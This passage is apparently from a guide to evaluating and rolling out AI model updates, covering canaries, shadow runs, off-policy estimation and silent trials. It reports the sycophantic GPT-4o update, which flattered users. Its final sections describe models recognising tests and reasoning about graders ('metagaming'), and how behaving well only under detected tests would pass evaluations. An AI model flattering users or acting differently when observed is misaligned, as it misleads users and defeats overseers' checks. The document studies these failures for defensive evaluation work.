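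*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* also recommends rolling back immediately if user satisfaction declines, but measured satisfaction is very noisy in a small canary. If customers rate 1% of the candidate's 4,800 answers, the retailer gets 48 ratings, and a satisfaction rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points. Automatically rolling back after any measured decline would often reject a candidate that customers like as much as the incumbent.

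If satisfaction falls, the candidate's share of users should instead stay the same while somebody reads the conversations. Wu and Xu record enough about each canary request to replay it on the reference version. If the reference version gives the same bad answer, the candidate probably isn't the cause.

The hardest decision comes when the measurements look good and experienced testers still have doubts. OpenAI faced it in April 2025.

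### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this version passed the company's checks.

The update combined several changes that OpenAI hoped would make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Changes that have been tested separately also need to be tested together.

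Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that these users were also more likely to return to it daily. But some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

The two accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users, and set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. None of OpenAI's deployment evaluations measured sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. The company decided that the positive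 results outweighed the testers' doubts, and launched.

Running the same A/B test on more users would probably not have helped. It would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion, because the test measured ratings, preferences between answers and usage, and flattery can improve all three.

Any serious harm may also have fallen on a small minority of users. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) had found that heavy emotional use was limited to a small group, and warned that effects on such a group might not show up in averages. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a candidate model doubled that rate, an A/B test would need about 34,000 users per group to detect the increase, as well as a way to count the cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that,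 at the time, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored the update for two days, and by Sunday the model's behaviour was clearly unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Releasing the update to 5% of users for a week might have produced the same complaints from far fewer people.

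As a stopgap during the rollback, the new prompt told the model to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" (Fortune, 2025). The old prompt had told it to match the user's "vibe", but OpenAI later confirmed that this line had not caused the problem (Willison, 2025). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned in Fortune that telling a model not to be sycophantic might teach it to be sycophantic only when it isn't obvious. If a quick fix has that effect, complaints will fall faster than the sycophancy does.

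The rollback did not fully solve the problem either. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also implicitly described as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to lose that version's improvements in maths, science and coding. A current model with a milder form of the same fault is a poor standard for judging a candidate, which is another reason to keep absolute limits and an older reference version.

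OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to measure sycophancy before deployment, improve its other evaluations and A/B tests, and announce even subtle updates. For some releases, volunteers would try the model first in an "alpha" phase. Volunteers can describe a fault, but people who enjoy testing new software are unlikely to represent the users most at risk.

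OpenAI kept at least part of this promise. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in early A/B tests of GPT-5's main chat model, sycophancy was less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. In October 2025 OpenAI also added a test for emotional reliance.

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the expert testers. But letting any uneasy tester block a release would also stop many good ones. When a tester objects, the retailer could instead pause the release for a few days while the testers devise a way to measure the problem. If they say that the candidate flatters customers, they can write 50 messages that invite flattery, collect both versions' answers, and ask colleagues to judge them without knowing which version wrote each.

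### Three faults that canaries missed at Anthropic

OpenAI's A/B test lacked the right measure. Anthropic had a different problem in August and September 2025, when three bugs in its serving software affected only some requests. They reached users even though the company normally relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measures, and its engineers made spot checks and released changes to small canary groups first.

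The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing software mistakenly sent some ordinary requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming feature that let a model read up to a million tokens at once. On 29 August, engineers changed how they spread the load between servers, and the affected share of Sonnet 4 requests then rose from 0.8% to an hourly peak of 16%. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the share of misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18%.

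The second bug came from a misconfiguration on 25 August that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit. A user who wrote in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer. Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters. An ordinary program can run this test without a grader, for example by counting Thai letters in English answers.

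The third fault had been hidden by the December 2024 workaround, which dealt with a mismatch in numerical precision between two parts of the software. Removing the workaround exposed an error in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results.

The error appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and turning on debugging tools could change it. A canary release with little traffic could easily miss such an error. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

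Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which helped hide the damage, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the company didn't immediately connect them to that day's routing change. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service. A chart of complaints that marks every change, including those expected to affect only load, would also help.

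### Looking at groups separately

Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misrouted answers were, but an example with assumed numbers shows why an average can hide such a fault. Suppose a model normally succeeds at 80% of tasks, and a fault lowers this to 60% on 0.8% of requests. The average falls by

0.008 × (80 − 60) = 0.16 percentage points.

Detecting this drop takes about 980,000 cases per version, according to the sample-size formula for comparing two versions. Within the affected group, the drop is 20 points, and about 80 cases per version are enough to detect it. If the fault spreads to 16% of requests, the average drops by 3.2 points, which takes about 2,600 cases per version to detect.

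The team has to know which group to examine. The retailer can record the server type, region, language, conversation length and time since the last message for every answer, then compare the versions within each category. Checking 20 groups raises the chance of a false alarm, so the retailer should require stronger evidence from each one. Dividing the 5% false-alarm rate by 20 raises the required sample from 80 to about 150 cases. For a group that makes up 0.8% of traffic, collecting 150 cases takes about 19,000 requests per version, roughly one-fiftieth of the number needed to compare overall averages.

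This works only if one of the recorded categories matches the fault. A team that logs the customer's country but not the server type could check every country and still miss a fault in one type of server. If routing keeps each user on one server, bad answers fall mostly on the same people. The retailer should also check whether a few customers have many failures, even when the average customer has almost none.

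### When the traffic itself is changing

Teams that rely on a canary's results assume that the weeks after full deployment will resemble the test period. That assumption is weak in late December, for example, when the retailer's customers begin to return gifts.

Sadeghian and colleagues tested their retraining system on this problem. The system retrains a model if it detects a change, has enough correct answers to learn from, and measures a set drop in accuracy. If it detects a change but another condition isn't met, it keeps the current model and alerts a person. Each retrained model goes through the two-stage canary. The system rolls back if the new model is clearly worse than the old one or than always guessing the most common answer, or if the incoming data look corrupt.

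They simulated this on 13 data streams, including records of electricity, flights and weather, giving one point per correct prediction and subtracting points for actions such as retraining. When the penalty for retraining was only as large as the loss from one wrong prediction, removing both the canary and the rollback raised the score on 11 of the 13 streams. On a stream of 581,012 forest records, the canary lowered the score by about 14,000 points because it kept rejecting new models that would have helped, while the outdated model kept making mistakes.

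The complete system did better when retraining carried a large penalty. On the forest stream, it beat three simpler policies at once if each retraining counted as much as roughly 150 to 1,700 wrong predictions. Only four streams had such a range.

One way of splitting the traffic made the canary's accuracy estimates 2.3 times as precise but did not improve the score on the electricity stream. Results from 300 predictions are a poor guide to the next 10,000 if the later ones differ. Reducing the canary's share from 20% to 10% gained about 12,400 points on one stream and lost about 2,900 on another, so the average gain over four streams did not apply to all of them.

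These simulations count every error equally and assume that correct answers eventually arrive. Neither holds for a retailer that might leak an address, so the study is not a reason to skip the canary. But it does show that waiting has a cost when the incumbent is getting worse. Suppose the returns policy changes, and the incumbent is now wrong in 3% of its answers and the candidate in 1%. Each week at 5% causes

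0.95 × 2,000 × 168 × 0.02 ≈ 6,400 wrong answers

that the candidate would have avoided. The retailer can weigh this figure against its estimate of the harm from a bad candidate.

Sadeghian and colleagues also warn against rolling back just because the two versions disagree. After a change of policy, a correct candidate will disagree with an outdated incumbent on almost every question about it. The retailer should look at both versions' error rates:

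| Candidate compared with the incumbent | Incumbent compared with its usual level | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | Normal or worse | Roll back |
| About the same | Normal | Continue the soak period |
| About the same | Worse | Keep the incumbent, alert a person and check the data |
| Better | Worse | Check the data, then consider shortening the remaining steps |

Checking the data matters because a fault in a data feed can look like a change in customers' needs. If the delivery company starts sending wrong dates, both versions will give wrong answers, and retraining on those dates would make the answers worse. Sadeghian and colleagues therefore block retraining after a rollback caused by corrupt data, but lift the block once 200 inputs in a row look clean.

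This rule made no significant difference compared with a fixed waiting time on the stream they had planned to use for the test. They then built a stream in which a real change soon followed the corruption. In all 30 runs on that stream, the fixed wait blocked retraining when the real change arrived, and average accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 67.0% under their rule. Since they designed the stream to trigger this problem, the result shows only that a fixed wait can fail in this way. The retailer could likewise resume a paused release once the delivery feed has been correct for a set number of orders, instead of on a fixed date.

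## Estimating effects that a shadow run never produces

A canary is slow and exposes some customers to the candidate's mistakes. A shadow run avoids both problems, but its log contains only the situations that the incumbent's replies led to, and the candidate's replies would have led some customers to different ones.

### How one reply changes the fifth turn

Suppose a customer writes that a new kettle leaks. The incumbent model asks for the order number, while the candidate, running in shadow, asks where the water comes out. Both replies are reasonable, and a grader would pass both.

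The customer sees only the incumbent's question and sends the number. The incumbent replies that the return period ended two days ago. The customer objects, then threatens a bad review, and in the fifth turn asks for a refund as a goodwill gesture. If the candidate had been replying instead, the customer would have answered that the water comes from under the lid. After two failed attempts to reseat the lid, the customer might have noticed water on the power base and asked in the fifth turn whether the kettle was safe to switch on.

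In the shadow log, the candidate's fifth reply answers the request for a goodwill refund, a message it might never have received. The log has no reply to the safety question, and a wrong answer to that question could injure someone.

Small differences add up over a conversation. If each reply has a 10% chance of changing the customer's next message in a way that matters, the customer's fifth message in the log matches the one the candidate would have received in 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of conversations. The first message always matches. The retailer can therefore calculate violation rates separately for each turn and trust the early ones most.

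### Reweighting what the incumbent did

The retailer can estimate some of the candidate's effects from the incumbent's log, provided that the incumbent sometimes acted at random. For example, the log might contain 1,000 comparable complaints. The software escalated 100 of them, chosen at random, to an employee, and 80 of those ended well. The assistant handled the other 900 itself, and 450 ended well. The retailer wants to know how well a candidate that escalates half of such complaints would do.

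Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, answer such questions with importance sampling, the same technique that can estimate the rate of rare harmful answers. Here each logged outcome gets a weight:

estimate = average of outcome × *p*(candidate takes the logged action) / *p*(incumbent takes it).

A good outcome counts as 1 and a bad one as 0. The candidate is five times as likely as the incumbent to escalate, so each escalated case gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Each of the others gets 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.556. The result is

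(80 × 5 + 450 × 0.556) / 1,000 ≈ (400 + 250) / 1,000 = 65%,

compared with 53% for the incumbent.

The random choice is essential because employees who picked the 100 cases themselves might have picked easy ones. Bottou and colleagues illustrate the danger with two treatments for kidney stones. A less invasive treatment succeeded in 83% of patients and open surgery in 78%. But surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). The less invasive treatment looked better overall because doctors had given it mostly to patients with small stones, who do well under either treatment. Splitting the patients by stone size corrects the comparison, but this is possible only because the size had been recorded.

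Unequal weights also make the estimate less precise. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a paper on training language models, measures the loss with the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is

1,000² / (100 × 5² + 900 × 0.556²) ≈ 360,

so the 1,000 logged cases are worth about as much as 360 that the candidate had handled itself.

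Bottou and colleagues tested the method on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. An advertisement needed a minimum score to appear in the prominent position above the search results. For five weeks, on 22 million result pages, the software multiplied these minimums by a random number, usually between about 0.5 and 1.7. From the logged results, the team estimated how different minimums would have changed clicks, revenue and the number of prominent advertisements. The estimates closely matched the results from a second group of pages, where the minimums were about 18% lower. The random changes themselves had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

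The retailer could introduce similar variation by escalating a few per cent of ordinary complaints at random and logging the probability each time. This suits actions that do little harm when unnecessary. Issuing refunds or revealing addresses at random would be irresponsible.

### Actions that the incumbent never takes

If the incumbent never escalates, the formula divides by zero, and a better formula would not help because the log contains no escalation outcomes. Suppose the incumbent handled 1,000 complaints without escalating any, and 500 ended well. Escalation might have succeeded every time or never, and the log would be the same. A candidate that escalates half of the cases could therefore achieve anywhere from 25% to 75% good outcomes, and a million more cases from the same incumbent would not narrow that range.

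Bottou and colleagues calculate two separate margins of error for this reason. One reflects the limited number of cases, and collecting more of the same data shrinks it. The other reflects uncertainty about actions that the old system rarely or never took. When the second margin is wide, the team has to change which actions the system tries.

Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, call such gaps "audit blind spots" and fill them with a limited number of targeted trials. They choose trials that reduce the mismatch between the collected data and the new system's behaviour. In the escalation example, the mismatch is the sum, over both actions, of the candidate's share squared divided by the action's share of the data. If the retailer adds 100 randomly selected complaints that it escalates on purpose, the mismatch falls from infinity to

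0.5² / (100/1,100) + 0.5² / (1,000/1,100) ≈ 3.

Dividing the 1,100 cases by this figure gives an effective sample of about 360. A hundred well-chosen cases have made a useless log informative.

Li and colleagues' method also requires each trial to reach a situation through steps that could really occur. To learn how customers behave after two failed attempts to reseat a lid, the retailer needs conversations that lead to that point. In two simulated environments and a driving study based on real recordings, the method gave more accurate estimates than logs alone or other ways of choosing trials. But the trials involve real actions, so for the retailer they amount to a small canary release and need the same safeguards.

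### Why the weights fail for whole conversations

Escalation is a single choice between two options. Even if an assistant picks one of two actions at random in each of ten turns, only 1 conversation in 1,024 follows the candidate's choices all the way through. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the variance of the weights in an example as the number of steps grows:

| Steps | Variance of the weights |
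|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 14.4 |
| 16 | 256 |
| 32 | 73,000 |
| 64 | 5.8 billion |

The survey's estimate of the last figure, from 100,000 simulated runs, was lower than the figure for 32 steps, which is impossible for the true value. Runs with enormous weights are so rare that none appeared in the sample. A team that judged its precision from such a sample would be badly overconfident.

For language models, every token is a step. If the candidate assigns each token of a logged 200-token answer a probability 5% higher than the incumbent does, the answer's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰ ≈ 17,000. If each probability is 5% lower, the weight is close to zero. Many suppliers also keep these probabilities secret.

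One workaround is to reweight a coarse choice, such as whether to escalate, and ignore the exact words. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) does this for an assistant's choices of tool and style, one turn at a time, and makes no claim about the value of a whole conversation. Its pilot log covered only 23 sessions. The researchers also had to reconstruct the probabilities of the assistant's logged choices, and their estimates for tool choice were off by 16 percentage points on average. Logging each probability when the assistant acts removes the need to reconstruct it.

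The retailer can learn how customers react to whole answers by combining replay with a small experiment. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, consider logs in which users chose their own model. Someone who likes short answers may pick a terse model and also rate it highly, so the model's average rating reflects its users' taste as well as its quality. To correct for this, a small experiment assigns models at random and measures how people rate a given answer to a given request. The team then replays many stored requests through each model and uses the experiment's results to score the answers.

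Jin and Syrgkanis prove that these two sources are enough to compare the models. The large log only makes the estimate more precise. They compared six estimation methods, most of which use the log, and none was best in every test. The proof requires the replayed answers to resemble answers that people in the experiment received. It covers only self-contained requests, so it would apply to the first answer about the kettle but not to the fifth.

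*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) evaluates a new model's answers when only the old model's answers have human ratings. It matches old and new answers by meaning, measures how far automatic scores differ from the human ratings on the old answers, and uses those differences to correct the scores of similar new answers. The method needs no token probabilities, but it evaluates only the answers, not what customers do next. For agents, *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes training a model to simulate what follows each action, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the simulation.

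### Recorded and interactive tests in driving

Developers of self-driving cars have measured how misleading recorded data can be. In an open-loop test, a planner (the software that chooses the car's path) receives recorded scenes and proposes a path, but its proposal doesn't change the rest of the recording. In a closed-loop test, the planner steers a simulated car, and each move affects what it faces next.

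*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) used both the recorded and the interactive test on scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of 1,300 hours of real driving. The recorded test compared each proposed path with the human driver's over eight seconds. The interactive test lasted 15 seconds per scenario and penalised collisions, leaving the road and failing to make progress. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

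| Planner | Recorded test | Interactive test, with other cars reacting |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open, a small neural network | 86 | 54 |
| IDM, a rule for following the car ahead | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed, which simulates 15 paths and picks the best | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid, a combination of PDM-Open's and PDM-Closed's approaches | 84 | 92 |
| The human driver's recorded path | 100 | 80 |

PDM-Open plans using only the centre line of its lane and the car's own motion, ignoring all other vehicles. It still beat the other planners on recordings. In one interactive scenario, it began to extrapolate its own small errors after half a second and eventually left the road. The human driver's path received a perfect score on the recording but only 80 once other cars reacted, because a fixed path can't respond to them.

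PDM-Hybrid did well on both tests, so the two scores need not conflict. But it uses its learned component only for the part of the path more than two seconds ahead, which the simulator doesn't use for steering. The component therefore doubled the recorded score without changing how the car drove. PDM-Closed's 92 also calls for some caution, because the planner chooses paths by rules similar to the benchmark's scoring rules.

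Better measures narrow the gap between recorded and interactive results. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for several driving systems. Across seven of them, distance from the human path had a rank correlation of only −0.36 with the interactive score, where −1 would mean that smaller errors always went with better driving. A newer recorded score, which checks for collisions and leaving the road and also measures progress, had a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. The difference is large, though both correlations are based on few systems.

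The newer score still ranked some systems wrongly. A cautious system called SafeDrive came third on recordings but fifth in interactive tests, which penalise driving too slowly. *WorkIng* (2026), a set of driving tests around roadworks, points out that a recorded test can't reveal a planner that trades safety for progress, because the recording fixes how far the car gets.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that recorded tests often give low scores to valid alternatives, while interactive results depend on the simulator and the car's controls. It recommends using at least one test of each kind. The retailer can similarly grade replayed answers against its policy rather than by their similarity to the incumbent's answers, then have employees hold whole conversations with the candidate. Replay fixes the length of each conversation, so only the employee conversations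 would expose a candidate that avoids mistakes by asking more questions than customers will tolerate.

### Why the gap may matter less in chat

The driving results seem to conflict with OpenAI's experience, because simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve Williams and colleagues' forecasts in preliminary experiments.

Williams and colleagues forecast only misbehaviour that graders could label in a single reply, such as hateful content or an invented tool result, which can occur regardless of what happens next. They did not try to forecast whether people solved their problems, complained or came back. The candidate models were also closely related to the ones they replaced, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results provide little evidence about a step-change in what a model can do, such as a major new tool.

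The multi-turn result also does not prove that later turns are unimportant. Simulating several turns requires a stand-in for the user, and an unconvincing one could cancel any benefit. A person may also correct a conversation that has gone slightly wrong, whereas nothing corrects a simulated car whose planner keeps extrapolating its own errors.

For a new version of the same model with the same tools, replay is therefore a reasonable way to estimate how often its replies wrongly promise refunds. The retailer still needs a canary to compare the share of problems each version solves.

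### Silent trials in medicine

Hospitals have their own version of shadow mode, called a silent trial, in which a model makes predictions about current patients but their clinicians don't see them.

Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants' swollen kidneys would need surgery. On held-out data from the original collection, its AUROC was 0.90. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random kidney that needed surgery above a random one that didn't. In a silent trial on 523 kidneys between August and December 2020, the model's AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing, and at the chosen threshold it flagged every kidney.

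The new patients were younger, and a different proportion had the problem on the right side. Giving the model this information raised the score only to 0.51. The main cause was that the new images were PNG files, while the original ones were JPEGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the score to about 0.85. After retraining, the model scored 0.91 to 0.92 in a second silent trial. A fault like this is easy to repair, but it could have done harm if doctors had relied on the predictions.

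*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that find side effects of cancer treatment in doctors' notes. On past notes, the system's F1 score, which combines the share of real cases it finds with the share of its findings that are right, was 0.92 for current side effects. During three months of silent use on 884 notes, the score was 0.72 for current events and 0.79 for past ones. The scores from silent use also covered labels for severity and cause, so the drop doesn't precisely measure how much worse the system did on new notes.

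A silent run can also expose broken data connections and badly chosen training data, according to *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running such models in hospitals. For example, a team may have excluded patients from the training data for reasons that nobody could know when the model makes its prediction. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* adds that a silent run shows how many alerts staff would receive.

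A silent trial can't show whether patients would be better off. The kidney model was meant to spare infants painful tests and bring necessary operations forward. In a silent trial, doctors order the same tests as before, so even a perfect model wouldn't spare any infant a test. The trial also can't show whether doctors would trust a wrong prediction or ignore a right one.

Gallifant and colleagues therefore ran a separate randomised experiment in which 17 research staff reviewed notes with and without the system's help. With help, the median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds, and the reviewers agreed with one another much more often. Reviewers who follow the same suggestion agree even when it is wrong, so higher agreement does not establish higher accuracy. The share of fully correct reviews did rise, but accuracy on severity did not clearly improve. The experiment measured only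 the staff's work, and measuring effects on patients' health would need another trial.

*AI as an intervention* recommends both silent trials and estimates from past data before a randomised trial. But *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for silent trials. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, Melissa McCradden, one of Kwong's co-authors, leads a project to write guidelines and would like silent trials to become mandatory.

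### Effects that grow with time or exposure

Even a canary can miss effects that depend on how many people use the candidate and for how long. The estimate of 65% good outcomes was based on employees handling escalated cases as well as before, but the candidate, fully deployed, would send them five times as many. A 5% canary would barely test this, since it would raise the share of cases escalated only from 10% to 12%. With half the customers on the candidate, the share would be 30%, and a backlog of escalated cases might become visible.

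**Customers adapt.** Bottou and colleagues note that users who see too many irrelevant advertisements can learn to ignore all advertisements, or switch to a competitor. Their Bing experiment deliberately excluded such reactions by randomising each page separately, regardless of the user. The retailer's canary keeps each customer on one version, so customers can adapt to it, but a short canary gives them little time to do so. If customers write once every three months on average, only about 1% will write twice in two weeks. Keeping a group on the old version for several months gives a better comparison.

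**Attackers adapt.** Someone may discover that the candidate refunds a broken kettle without a photograph if the customer tells a particular story. During a 5% canary, a fraudster needs about 20 accounts on average to reach the candidate once. After promotion, the trick works from every account, so fraudsters have more reason to share it. Seeing little fraud during a canary is therefore weak evidence that there will be little after promotion. Employees who try to cheat the candidate during quarantine can find some tricks earlier.

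**Outputs return as inputs.** The candidate may write a note in a customer's record and read it a month later. It may also change the data that the retailer uses to train the next model. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* warns of such feedback when staff act on a model's predictions. If an alert flags 100 patients, 80 of whom would get worse without treatment, and treatment keeps 60 of those 80 from getting worse, the record shows only 20 patients getting worse. The alert appears to have been wrong 80 times instead of 20. A model trained on this record would stop raising useful alerts.

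| Effect | Earliest stage that can reveal it | What to monitor after promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Different later turns | Quarantine, with whole conversations | Unusual conversations and new kinds of customer |
| Overloaded staff | A canary at a large share | Waiting times in the busiest weeks |
| Customers' new habits | A canary that keeps the same customers for weeks | Repeat contacts, compared with a group on the old version |
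| New forms of fraud | Quarantine, for tricks that employees can invent | Sudden clusters of similar refund requests |
| Errors in stored notes | Quarantine or a canary, if customers return | A monthly sample of notes, checked against the original conversations |
| Distorted training data | None, until the team trains another model | A small random group without the intervention, where withholding it is harmless |

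Monitoring, like the earlier stages, needs limits and named people. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* reports that reviews widely recommend monitoring medical models but rarely specify what result should prompt action or who must respond. In one review it cites, 84% of frameworks for introducing such models covered planning and only 24% covered improvement after deployment. For refund fraud, the retailer could decide before promotion that 20 similar claims in a day will suspend automatic refunds until a named employee has read the claims.

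## Judging whether the model will behave the same after promotion

New customers and new forms of fraud change what the candidate has to deal with after promotion. The candidate might also answer the same messages differently once it is live. Results from a stage are evidence about later behaviour only if the model doesn't act differently because of something that distinguishes the stage from deployment. For any given message, the condition is

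P(violation | message, stage) = P(violation | message, deployment).

A model's information about its situation comes only from its training and its input. Suppose the retailer copies a customer's opening message to the candidate in shadow mode, with the same prompt, settings and servers as after promotion. The candidate receives exactly the tokens it would receive if it were live, so it cannot detect that its answer will only be logged. It may be able to detect this once the input differs from live input. From the second message on, the conversation contains the incumbent's replies rather than the candidate's own. A replayed message may have last month's date, and a simulated payment service may word its replies oddly.

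### Innocent causes, recognised tests and learned triggers

Most differences in behaviour after promotion have innocent causes. A candidate that worked well for thirty employees may do badly with customers because the live prompt has an extra line, because it now has a refund tool, or because some conversations run to forty messages. Models that recognise tests and learned triggers are different problems. A learned trigger is a feature of the input that training has tied to a particular behaviour, and it can work even if the model has no notion of being tested.

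| Cause | Example | How the retailer can look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed conditions | The assistant gains a refund tool after the canary | Compare the release records, and repeat the stage with the live configuration |
| A recognised test | A fake-looking reply from a tool makes the model more careful, or less | Remove the clues and see whether the violation rate changes |
| A learned trigger | The model writes flawed code when the prompt mentions a certain year | Vary dates, names and phrases while keeping the task the same |

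The retailer can test a suspected clue. It runs 1,000 stored messages twice, once with "test shop" in the address of the refund tool and once with the live shop's address, while the same simulator answers both. If the candidate breaks a constraint 2 times with the first address and 20 times with the second, the address is affecting its behaviour. The experiment doesn't show whether the model recognised a test or learned an odd association, but either way the results from the test shop are a poor guide to live behaviour. This method finds only the clues that somebody thought to try.

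### How often models recognise a test

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each transcript as real use or a test, which measures whether the model can recognise a test when asked. Second, a monitor searched the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) for explicit statements that someone was testing the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended. Third, a monitor looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how graders or overseers will judge the work.

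| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Wrote that it was in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real deployment | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA, a private question set | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

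Across all the traditional tests, the detector was right 98.9% to 100% of the time. It relied largely on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Its false alarms in real use mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

These figures show why traditional tests can mislead. A model that behaved well whenever this detector would report a test, and badly otherwise, would pass practically every traditional test but misbehave in about 95% of real use. A simulated deployment would expose the misbehavior immediately, because the detector would also classify about 95% of the simulated conversations as real.

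The simulation still differed slightly from real use. About 21 simulated conversations explicitly mentioned an alignment test, compared with about 54 in a real sample of nearly the same size, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own earlier conversations. Before a release, a candidate has to continue another model's conversations, and it might detect that the earlier replies are not in its own style. During the canary, the retailer can check this by asking a separate copy of the candidate to tell replayed conversations from live ones.

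Agents get more clues that they are being tested, because a simulator has to invent some of their tools' replies. In OpenAI's simulation of GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 internal coding tasks, the model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs. The figure was 2.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. OpenAI puts more weight on a direct comparison, in which a judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Like the earlier realism score for Codex, this average could hide a minority of obviously fake runs.

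GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in this simulation, 53% fewer than the 73 GPT-5.6 Sol received. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had written about a possible test, the reduction was about 57%. The suspicions the models wrote down therefore don't explain the newer model's better result, although it could still have suspected a test without writing so.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested is harder to measure when the model doesn't write it down. The Mythos Preview system card estimates that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural suite. Researchers looked for this unwritten suspicion by analysing the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The rate isn't comparable with those for GPT-5.2, because the models, tests and methods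 differ, and it doesn't show how often the suspicion changed the model's behaviour.

More capable models have shown more awareness of being tested in some evaluations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found written signs of this awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at a high reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50.6% at the maximum setting. Because of these rates and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that seeing little misbehaviour in its tests was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

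thezvi concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, future versions will always be aware of evaluations. Yet a model that suspected a test all the time, including in real use, would behave the same way before and after promotion. The danger comes from telling the two apart. In a November study by OpenAI, reported in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model. They also did so in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real Codex sessions studied. Their suspicion carried some information about where they were, but it was often wrong.

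### What models do when they suspect a test

OpenAI reports that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. One might expect the opposite, with models behaving better when they suspect a test. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so such tests can help the retailer choose between two candidates even when they don't accurately predict how often either will break a constraint.

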